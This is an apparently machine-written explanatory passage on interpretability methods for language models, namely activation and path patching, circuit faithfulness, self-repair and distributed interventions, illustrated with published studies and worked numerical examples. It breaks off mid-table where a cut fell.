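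In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing results did not predict which layers were good places to edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should have worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

A successful edit shows that a layer can override the model's answer, but not that the layer produced the original answer, because many layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose that layer 16 adds 4 to the logit of "Paris", and that no other layer favours Paris or Rome. Editing layer 5 or layer 30 to add 6 to the logit of "Rome" whenever the subject is the Eiffel Tower would change the answer, although neither layer supplied the original fact.

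The mismatch therefore refutes the assumption that engineers can use tracing to choose where to edit, and it means that successful editing is not evidence that tracing found the right place. It doesn't invalidate the tracing measurements, because they concern activations in a network with unchanged weights. The sensitivity to noise and scoring is a better reason than the editing results to doubt that those measurements identify a lookup stage.

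### Patching a single connection

Patching a component changes the input of every later component. If the answer changes, the researcher knows that the component matters but not which later components used its output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes path patching, which restricts the change to one connection.

It works because the input to any component is a sum of earlier outputs. To test the connection from A to a later component B, the researcher takes B's clean input and exchanges only A's part of it:

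new input to B = clean input to B − A's clean output + A's counterfactual output

For example, suppose A outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the counterfactual, and everything else adds 7 to B's input. Path patching then lowers B's input from 10 to 8. Another component, C, may lie between A and B and respond to A. Ordinary patching would let C's response reach B, but path patching keeps C at its clean value. B then computes a new output from the changed input, and the layers after B run as usual. If the final answer changes, the direct connection from A to B can affect it.

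If B is an attention head, it has separate inputs that determine which positions it attends to and what it copies from them, so the researcher can patch each input separately to see which one A influences. Path patching tests whether A affects the output through B. To test whether A affects the output by any other route, the researcher can change A while holding B at its clean value.

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, so patching every head separately at one position takes 5,120 runs for each pair of prompts. Researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once, multiplying the change in each activation by the output's sensitivity to it. The estimate treats the network as locally linear, so they usually check the most important components with real patches.

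### Abstract rules in Llama 3.1 70B

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) make the most complete case for three successive stages. They gave Llama 3.1 70B sequences of random tokens in which the third token repeated either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). The model saw two complete examples and had to finish a third. It was right 95% of the time, and because the tokens were arbitrary, it could not rely on familiar word associations.

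Yang and colleagues propose that the model first converts tokens into abstract roles, such as "A", then predicts the next role, and finally retrieves the token that fills it. They wrote two kinds of input pairs to separate roles from tokens.

| | Role pair | Token pair |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest; ks ixe | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest; ks ixe |
| Right answer | ks | ks |
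| Other prompt | ilege iac iac; yi ptest ptest; ixe ks | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest; ixe ks |
| Right answer | ks | ixe |
| What changes | The rule, and so the role of "ks" | The token that fills each role |
| Answer expected after a successful patch | ixe | ixe |

In the role pair, "ks" is the right answer to both prompts. If an activation carries the answer itself, it is the same in both runs and patching it changes nothing. If it carries the rule or the role, the patched model should apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe". That is not the right answer to either prompt, so the patch cannot succeed by copying the other prompt's answer. In the token pair, the rule and the next role stay the same, so a patch can succeed only if the activation depends on the particular tokens.

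The score measures how far a patch moves the output towards the expected answer. If y is the right answer to the clean prompt and y* is the answer expected after the patch, then

s = [patched logit of y* − patched logit of y] − [clean logit of y* − clean logit of y]

Suppose the clean run gives "ks" a logit of 12 and "ixe" a logit of 9, and the patched run gives them 10.5 and 11. The score is then (11 − 10.5) − (9 − 12) = 3.5. Yang and colleagues averaged the scores over sets of tokens and over both rules, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

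Patches of whole layers already separated the effects by depth and position, and patches of single heads then identified three groups.

| Heads | Depth | Pair and position that reveal them | Where they look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | Role pair, last token of each example | From the third token back to the one it repeats |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | Role pair, end of the prompt | Last token of each example |
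| Retrieval heads | Late | Token pair, end of the prompt | The token in the unfinished example that is about to be the answer |

The attention patterns are useful extra evidence because the proposal predicts them and the patching scores don't depend on them directly. Yang and colleagues also ablated the heads in each group one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they ablated low-scoring heads from the same layers, or random heads, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result.

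They repeated the patching in 12 more models. The three groups of heads came in the same order in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The GPT-2 models, which did poorly on the task, did not clearly have symbol abstraction heads. The order was also the same on two other tasks, letter sequences and word analogies. However, the heads' scores on word analogies were only weakly or negatively correlated with their scores on the other tasks. If these are stages, different heads can carry out the same stage on different tasks.

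The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups still contain some information about the particular tokens. Even so, a probe trained on one set of tokens could identify the rule from completely different tokens with over 98% accuracy. A role could also simply be a position in the unfinished example. The right answer is always the example's first token under ABA and its second under ABB, so the role pair cannot distinguish "next comes role A" from "copy the first token".

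The results for separate groups also do not show whether the middle heads use the early heads' output. There is good indirect evidence that they do. A patch at an example's last token can affect the answer only if later attention carries the change to the end of the prompt, and the symbolic induction heads attend to those tokens. A direct test would patch the early heads while holding the middle heads at their clean values.

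### The same task in a small trained network

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on a shorter version of the task, with one example and two further tokens. They patched activations between prompts with different rules and found three symbol abstraction heads, all in layer 1. These heads attended back to the repeated token, and their outputs depended mainly on the rule.

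The rest of the mechanism was different. Li and Webb think the model keeps the two possible answers in separate subspaces, and that the rule determines which one later layers rotate into the position the output step reads from. They found neither symbolic induction heads nor retrieval heads. In support of such a change, a probe trained on one rule and tested on the other identified a token's role in layers 0–4 and the right answer in layers 7–11. But this part of the account rests on probes and plots of the activations, so it is less secure than the first step, which has patching evidence.

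Patching the final position also had an effect, but Li and Webb did not count it as evidence about the rule, because that position held a different token in each prompt. By contrast, both prompts in Yang and colleagues' pairs ended with the same separator.

To find out what makes a network learn roles, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token for each rule. They subtracted one average, added the other, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer.

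| Training data | Share of answers that switched |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 or more examples | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| Vocabulary of 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| Vocabulary of 500 or more tokens | Close to 100% |
| Every token always plays the same role | Near 0% |

With only 200 examples, the model failed on new prompts. With 100 tokens and two rules, it solved new prompts but hardly used roles, and began to use them only after much more training. So two networks can perform equally well on the same kind of prompt with different internal steps, and one network can change its steps after its accuracy has levelled off.

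A network made only of MLP layers switched its answers in all five training runs. It has no attention heads, so something else must represent the role. Li and Webb applied this intervention at every layer at once, so the result shows that the network uses the role but not at which layer.

### Language and concept in translation

Researchers sometimes patch between two prompts that differ in two variables and use the answer to infer which variable the patch transferred. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used translation prompts with different words and languages. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of a German word, and the other asked for the Chinese translation of a different French word. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt to the same layer at the last token of the second, one layer at a time.

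For example, suppose the German word means "dog" and the French word means "book". Each possible answer then indicates what the patch carried.

| Answer | What the patch carried |
|---|---|
| "Book" in Chinese | Neither variable |
| "Book" in Italian | The output language only |
| "Dog" in Chinese | The concept only |
| "Dog" in Italian | Both |

Dumas and colleagues found that the activation encodes the output language at an earlier layer than the concept. In the example, patching at successively later layers should therefore first produce "book" in Italian and then "dog" in Italian. The averages in *Separating Tongue from Thought* cover 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 concepts in the first prompts and 38 in the second. An earlier version, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, studied Llama 2.

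This order applies to the last token, just before the model outputs its translation, and doesn't show that the network determines the language before it identifies the word's meaning. The model might identify the concept early, at the position of the French or German word, and move it to the last token only after the language is already represented there. Patching the earlier token positions could show whether it does. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) have since used patching on translation prompts to track how shared concepts develop during the training of EuroLLM, a multilingual model.

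### Choosing an answer and choosing its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must decide which option is right and output that option's letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) argues that models do this in two steps. It tests Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on simple questions about colours and on school science questions.

Wong and colleagues' first evidence comes from probes. Just after the last option, a probe could identify the winning option from the middle layers. When they shuffled the letters but left the options in place, the probe still found the position of the right option but not its new letter. Close to the answer, it found the new letter but not the position. This fits a model that chooses an option first and looks up its letter later.

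For patching, they either exchanged the letters of two options or exchanged their contents, so that the right letter changed in both cases. They scored each patch by how much of the clean answer's logit it recovered:

faithfulness = (patched logit − counterfactual logit) / (clean logit − counterfactual logit)

The patch changed only the part of the activation that the winner probe reads. Just after the last option, where the probe could already identify the winner, the patch had a negligible effect on the answer. It had a large effect only at the last tokens before the answer. Similarly, a probe could read the object count from Huang and Chang's summary token before that token affected the output.

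Despite this failure, the model may already have selected an answer. The final tokens can also attend to each option directly, and the activations there still came from the counterfactual prompt. The early signal may be an unused copy, or the output may depend on it together with the signals at the options.

In another experiment, Wong and colleagues patched activations at the line break after each option, where a different probe could detect whether that option was right. They copied this correctness signal between options with the same letter or with the same content.

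| Matching the options by | Llama, letters exchanged | Llama, contents exchanged | Qwen, letters exchanged | Qwen, contents exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Content | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Wong and colleagues infer that this signal is tied to the letter, but a signal that means only "this option is right" would give the same pattern. If "white" is the right answer in both prompts, copying the signal from "white" to "white" replaces one "right" signal with another, so the answer should not change. Copying it from option A to option A marks a wrong option as right, so the model should answer "A". The high scores are therefore good evidence that the model uses its evaluation of each option, which supports the first step, but they do not show whether the signal is linked to a letter.

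### Building a representation and then using it

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also proposes two steps, in which early-to-middle layers build a representation that later layers use. In the main task, a model receives several descriptions with their matching words and must then supply the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right word 88% of the time.

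They looked for a subspace at the last token that kept a similar structure from the middle layers to the late ones. They then altered one part of the prompt at a time and restored only this subspace from the clean run:

patched stream = altered stream + P × (clean stream − altered stream)

P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. The percentages measure how much of the right word's lost log-probability was recovered.

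| Altered part of the prompt | Highest recovery | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 91% | Around 40 |
| Words in the examples | 88% | Around 40 |
| The new description | 98% | Around 42 |

When Xu and colleagues had altered the examples, recovery then declined, but when they had altered the new description, it was still 82% at layer 78. Patching single heads showed a similar pattern. The heads that mattered for the examples were in layers 17–40, while those that mattered for the new description included some in layers 33–42 and in the last two layers. These ranges overlap, so the model does not finish one job everywhere before it starts the other.

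The late persistence of the subspace is weaker evidence than it looks, since Xu and colleagues chose the subspace for its stability across those layers. The recovery is better evidence, and random subspaces of the same size recovered much less. However, a random subspace may contain little of the difference between the two runs. A fairer comparison would use a subspace that contains as much of the difference but has no special connection to concepts.

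Removing the subspace also did not destroy the behaviour. In the layers where removal had the largest effect, the log-probability of the right word fell by a little over 1, which divides its probability by about 3. This drop shrank with more examples. Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly normal performance except in the final layers. The subspace was therefore close to sufficient but not strictly necessary, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has other, partly overlapping routes to the answer.

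### Conditional rules and general rules

If a stage has finished using a piece of information, changing that information at its original position should no longer affect the answer. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* to compare two kinds of logical rule in GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model. They first trained the models to answer questions about short passages with "true", "false" or "unknown".

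For a conditional rule, such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the activation at "happy" with the activation at "great" from another prompt, then asked whether Dave is great. For a general rule, such as "All blue things are nice", they replaced the activation at "nice" in the same way. The score is the share of questions for which the model's answer would be correct if the rule had contained the new word.

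| | First layer | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule, GPT-2 | About 50% | About 5% from layer 6 |
| Conditional rule, DeepSeek | About 30% | Drops around layer 4 |
| Conditional rule, Gemma | About 25% | Drops around layer 7 |
| General rule, DeepSeek and Gemma | Around 40% or above | Roughly constant |

The score for general rules never fell below about 40% in GPT-2 either. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models finish processing the end of a conditional rule early, but return to the end of a general rule in every layer.

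The result for conditional rules is consistent with information moving from one token to others and no longer being needed at its source. The result for general rules is harder to accept, because patching the changed word after the last layer should have no effect. The changed word comes before the question, these models normally read their answer from the last token, and no layers remain to carry information between the two. A score that stays near 40% in every layer therefore cannot come entirely from the patch. Some of it probably comes from questions on which the model would have given the expected answer without the patch.

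The prompts also differed in more than one respect. "All blue things are nice" became "All green things are great", so the activation at "great" could carry information about green things as well. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect how the models process words in general instead of how they reason. Using prompts that differ only in the last word of the rule, and subtracting the score that the model gets with no patch, would make the comparison much clearer. If general rules still had an effect in later layers where conditional rules did not, that would be good reason to think that the two take different numbers of layers to process.

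## Changing several components at once: redundancy and interaction

Patching one component at a time can miss a component whose work another can take over, and it can misjudge components that matter only in combination. To find such cases, researchers change several components in the same run. They have done this most thoroughly for one small task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads.

### The indirect-object circuit

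In the indirect-object task, a model is given an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict the next word, which should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace this behaviour backwards from the output. Their counterfactual sentences kept the same wording but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They proposed a circuit of 26 heads.

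| Heads | Number | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Detection heads (duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads) | 9 | Register that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
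| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names, and contribute more when the name movers are missing |

Detection, inhibition and copying look like successive stages, and Wang and colleagues tested what information passes from the first to the second. They replaced the outputs of detection heads with outputs from sentences that gave a different position for the first "John". This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect, so the detection heads mainly pass on the name's position. When they patched the connection from the inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to "John".

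They then ablated all three name movers together, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated, other heads now affected the output directly. They called the eight heads with the strongest effect "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two tend to copy "John".

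### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside their circuit with averages over the counterfactual sentences. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance. Some researchers report this gap as faithfulness, where 0 is best, while others, like Wong and colleagues in their multiple-choice experiments, report a ratio, where 1 is best.

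A smaller circuit without the backup heads and negative name movers had a gap of only 0.1. It would therefore rank higher on faithfulness alone, even though it leaves out known parts of the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them, as in the OR network. Either circuit is perfectly faithful by itself but doesn't fully explain how the network works.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. If a circuit is complete, removing any set of its heads, K, should affect the circuit and the whole model equally:

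incompleteness = |performance of circuit without K − performance of model without K|

In the example with two identical circuits, K can be the entire circuit that the researcher found. Removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model still works because it has the other circuit, so the score is large.

When Wang and colleagues chose K at random, or removed one whole group of heads, the scores were small. But when they added heads to K one at a time to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore describes the intact model's main route to the answer well, but it does not predict how the model responds to every kind of damage.

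### Self-repair

In self-repair, other components make up for part of what an ablation removed. Researchers measure it by comparing the ablated component's direct effect with the total effect of ablating it. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the correct answer's logit at the unembedding step. The total effect is the change in that logit after all later components have responded.

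Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

A researcher who ranked components by ablation alone would credit this head with 0.2. If the repair were complete, the head would appear to do nothing, although it contributed 0.5 in the intact network.

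*The Hydra Effect* measured how later layers compensate for an ablated layer in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation might also disrupt later layers, but the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less.

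At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was strongly related to the size of the removed contribution, and at layer 23 a linear fit explained 92% of the variation. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from it.

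Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct next token's score.

The network appeared to compensate even for the loss of heads in the last layer, although no later head or MLP could respond. The cause is the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For example, suppose the right answer's logit is 10, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Across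 many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure.

They also found that small sets of MLP neurons partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

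### Backup or released opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is of this last kind. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues adjusted their signal by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

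contribution = own + γ × λ

Suppose a direction has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5. Its contribution is −0.3 in the normal run, 0.2 when the core signal is neutral and 0.7 when the signal is reversed. The direction responds to the signal in the same proportion throughout, and its contribution already counted against the verdict in the normal run. To a researcher who measured only the reversed case, it would look like a backup that had switched on.

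Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted responses at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had not used for fitting, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

These results are good evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal disappears. They don't show how common opposition is, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. A direction that ends up supporting the right answer also does more than stop opposing it, even if its response follows a straight line.

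Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, even with nothing ablated, each layer's update tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed with it. Removing a layer in these models should therefore also remove some of the correction that follows it. But GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern, so opposition between neighbouring layers cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

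Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the contributions to self-repair on the indirect-object task. They ablated heads that copy the right name and split the result into

loss at the output = removed contribution − released opposition − response of other components − change in normalisation

Copy-suppression heads, like the negative name movers, lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. When the ten strongest copying heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Weaker suppression by the copy-suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this, and the response of other components accounted for 0.51.

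The amount of compensation varied with model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from Pythia 410M, the network made up about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. After the same removal, Pythia 12B was still down about 0.38 logits. The smaller model's copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so they can offset much more of a loss by subtracting less.

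Gupta and colleagues tested whether the responses protect the output by holding the responding heads at their clean activations after the ablation. The table gives the losses in logits, where a negative loss means the output improved.

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Loss when all heads can respond | −0.07 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
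| Loss with backup heads held clean | 0.08 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| Loss with backup and copy-suppression heads held clean | 0.73 | 1.77 | 1.02 |

When Gupta and colleagues held the backup heads at their clean values, the loss increased in all six models they tested, so these heads' responses protect the output. In Pythia 12B, the loss grew by 0.30 logits, although the heads outside the ablated and copy-suppression groups had increased their combined direct contribution by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses partly cancel in that total, but they have not tested this. The experiment doesn't show whether a backup head began to support the right name or stopped opposing it.

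### How noising and denoising rank the same heads

Self-repair affects noising and denoising differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured the effects of both for every head in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 sentence pairs. The counterfactual sentence in each pair had three unrelated names.

Denoising and noising can give very different effects for the same component, as they do for the name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from 0). Denoising it, which measures the pure indirect effect, raised the logit difference by 2.575. The interaction term was −2.281, so the noising effect was only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. L9H9 can therefore raise the logit difference substantially by itself, but noising it has little effect when the rest of the network has the clean input.

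| Heads | Interaction | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover L9H9 | Negative | 1 | 12 |
| Four backups that resemble name movers | Negative | 4–12 | 15–128 |
| Nine detection heads | Positive | 19–139 | 2–26 |

A researcher who ranked the heads by noising and kept the top 26 would miss some of the backups, while one who ranked them by denoising would miss all but one of the detection heads. Denoising misses them because a detection head cannot produce the answer alone. The counterfactual sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy even if the researcher restores the signal that marks the repeated name.

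The choice of counterfactual sentence also determines which heads patching identifies. When the researchers instead swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads much more similarly (correlation 0.919, compared with 0.509 for unrelated names). But all four induction heads, including one that had ranked second, fell out of the top 26 by noising. This is probably because swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout the sentence leaves the repeated name in the same positions. The detection heads mainly pass on a location, so their signal hardly changes and patching it has little effect. The interactions are therefore small for this closer pair of sentences partly because patching misses a step of the computation.

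### Ablating heads in groups

When a researcher ablates two parts together, the result may differ from the sum of their separate effects. The difference is the cross-interaction:

cross-interaction = loss from ablating both − loss from ablating A − loss from ablating B

If A and B are redundant, ablating either alone has no effect, but ablating both destroys the answer, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If A feeds B, ablating either destroys the answer and ablating the other as well has no further effect, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Redundancy has the opposite sign in the single-component interaction term, where the OR network gave −1.

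All 36 pairs of one detection head and one inhibition head had a negative cross-interaction, between −0.004 and −0.503 logits. A chain from detection to inhibition would produce this. But a network that needs two independent signals would also give −1, so the evidence for the order of the steps still comes mainly from path patching.

Only some of the backup heads contributed more to the answer after the researchers ablated the name movers. The noising effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect as before. They seem to be additional name movers that work all the time, although noising them in the intact network has little effect.

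The most surprising result came from ablating whole groups.

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other heads was −2.52 logits. The other heads help the answer by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact but push the output towards the wrong name by 1.08 logits when it is ablated, so ablating them as well reduces the damage.

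The damage from ablating a circuit therefore doesn't measure the share of the behaviour that the circuit produces. Part of the 4.75 comes from other heads that produce the wrong answer when they lose their normal input. The 1.44 is also the circuit's faithfulness gap in this experiment, about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported. They used average activations instead of activations from one counterfactual sentence, and kept the circuit's heads only at particular token positions.

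### Does a head's measured effect carry over?

Despite these interactions, Kadu and colleagues found a case where measurements of single heads are good predictors of what happens when another head changes.

Their 185 runs had shown how much more visible an interaction becomes when a researcher patches two sites together, not how large it is. To measure an actual interaction, they chose the connection from inhibition heads to name movers in GPT-2 small and ran what they call a transport test. They replaced an inhibition head's output with u and a name mover's output with v, in every combination. With 0 for the clean output, the contrast is

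T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

Suppose that replacing the name mover's output lowers the logit difference by 0.50 when the inhibition head is clean and by 0.49 when it is not. T is then 0.01, and using the original measurement for the case where the inhibition head is not clean gives an error of 2%.

Kadu and colleagues tested twelve pairs of heads on three prompts, with 256 combinations in each run. In the median run, the root mean square of T over the combinations was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. The largest error for a single combination in each run had a median of 17.4%. For all eight sentence templates in a replication on 24 new prompts, the average size of T stayed within the limits they had set in advance.

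They still call the result exploratory because one planned comparison failed. They wanted to test whether the interaction was larger than in pairs with early heads that have no known role in the task, but in most of those control pairs it was too small to distinguish reliably from numerical error.

The 2.62% result is compatible with L9H9's interaction of −2.281 because the experiments change different things. The interaction term compares L9H9's effect when the rest of the network has the clean input with its effect when the rest has the counterfactual input. The transport test changes one inhibition head and also forces the name mover's output. Forcing that output excludes the main way inhibition heads affect the answer, which is by changing where the name movers attend. The test shows that the later computation nearly adds the two forced outputs together, but it doesn't show that the heads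 work independently.

Kadu and colleagues also fitted a cubic model to the single-site data and used it to predict T. The model's typical error was 7.45 logits, whereas predicting that T was zero gave an error of 0.010.

### Searching without trying every combination

Testing every subset of the 26 circuit heads would take 67 million ablations, and testing every subset of all 144 heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing every pair of the 144 heads would take only 10,296, which is feasible in a small model. But testing pairs can miss redundancy among three or more heads, because performance drops only when all of them are ablated.

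A common compromise is greedy search, which adds one head at a time and always chooses the head that most improves a score for the whole set. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used a score that combines removal and recovery. They gave Pythia 410M long sequences with either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or 150 Bs and 50 Cs, and measured how much this changed the model's preference between two answer words. They call that change the count effect. The two parts of the score are

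removal = 1 − |count effect after ablation| / |count effect|

recovery = 1 − |count effect − change caused by patching| / |count effect|

To measure recovery, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from the other count condition. They did this in both directions, which amounts to noising and denoising, and averaged the results. If the count effect is 2 and ablation reduces it to 0.4, removal is 0.8. If patching changes the preference by 1.5, recovery is 0.75, but a change of 3 overshoots the count effect and gives a recovery of only 0.5.

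The OR network shows why the combination helps. Ablating either m or b alone leaves the output unchanged because the other still produces it, so removal is 0 for each. Adding either one would therefore not improve the score in a greedy search based only on removal. But denoising m restores the full output, so average recovery is 0.5 and a search that uses both scores can select m. Once m is in the set, adding b raises both scores to 1.

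Li and colleagues removed 65.5–91.6% of the count effect, depending on the order of the symbols, by intervening on sets of 1 to 12 of the model's 384 heads. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2–7%. In a separate test, they selected eight heads using symbol sequences with yes/no answers, then ablated them while the model judged which of two states had more written reports in its favour. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets. The heads therefore affect performance beyond the sequences used to find them, but they may help the model write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the evidence.

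Greedy search does not guarantee the best set. The usual mathematical guarantee requires that adding a head never lowers the score, but in these tests 17–31% of additions did lower it. Li and colleagues compared the search with all 256 possible combinations in small pools of eight heads. The greedy sets scored at most 0.043 below the best ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Greedy search therefore worked well in those pools, but a search through hundreds of heads could still miss a group that has no effect until all its members are in the set.

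## Exchanging one variable inside a distributed representation

Patching heads or layers replaces their entire activations, which can hold several variables at once, so it can change more than the intended variable. A network can also spread one variable over many neurons that carry other information, in which case patching a few neurons changes parts of several variables. To exchange a single variable, researchers have to find its subspace, the set of directions in activation space where the network stores it.

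### Why exchanging neurons can fail

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and its output is positive only when both are 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. If h₁ stored x₁, copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) would have the same effect as changing x₁ to 1, and the output would become positive.

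| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| Counterfactual input (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| Clean input, h₁ exchanged | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 |
| Clean input, x₁ exchanged after undoing the rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Exchanging the neuron fails even though the network answers all four possible inputs correctly and the hidden layer fully encodes x₁. If the researcher first rotates the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly x₁. Exchanging that coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives the right output. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) state the general problem, which is that an ordinary intervention overwrites a neuron completely and so cannot isolate a quantity that shares its neurons with others.

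### Comparing a network with a proposed algorithm

To judge an exchange, a researcher needs to know what output it should produce, and can work this out from a proposed algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

The Stanford AI Lab explains this with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers, then adds the third.

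| Run of the algorithm | Intermediate sum | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 5] | 4 | 5 | 9 |
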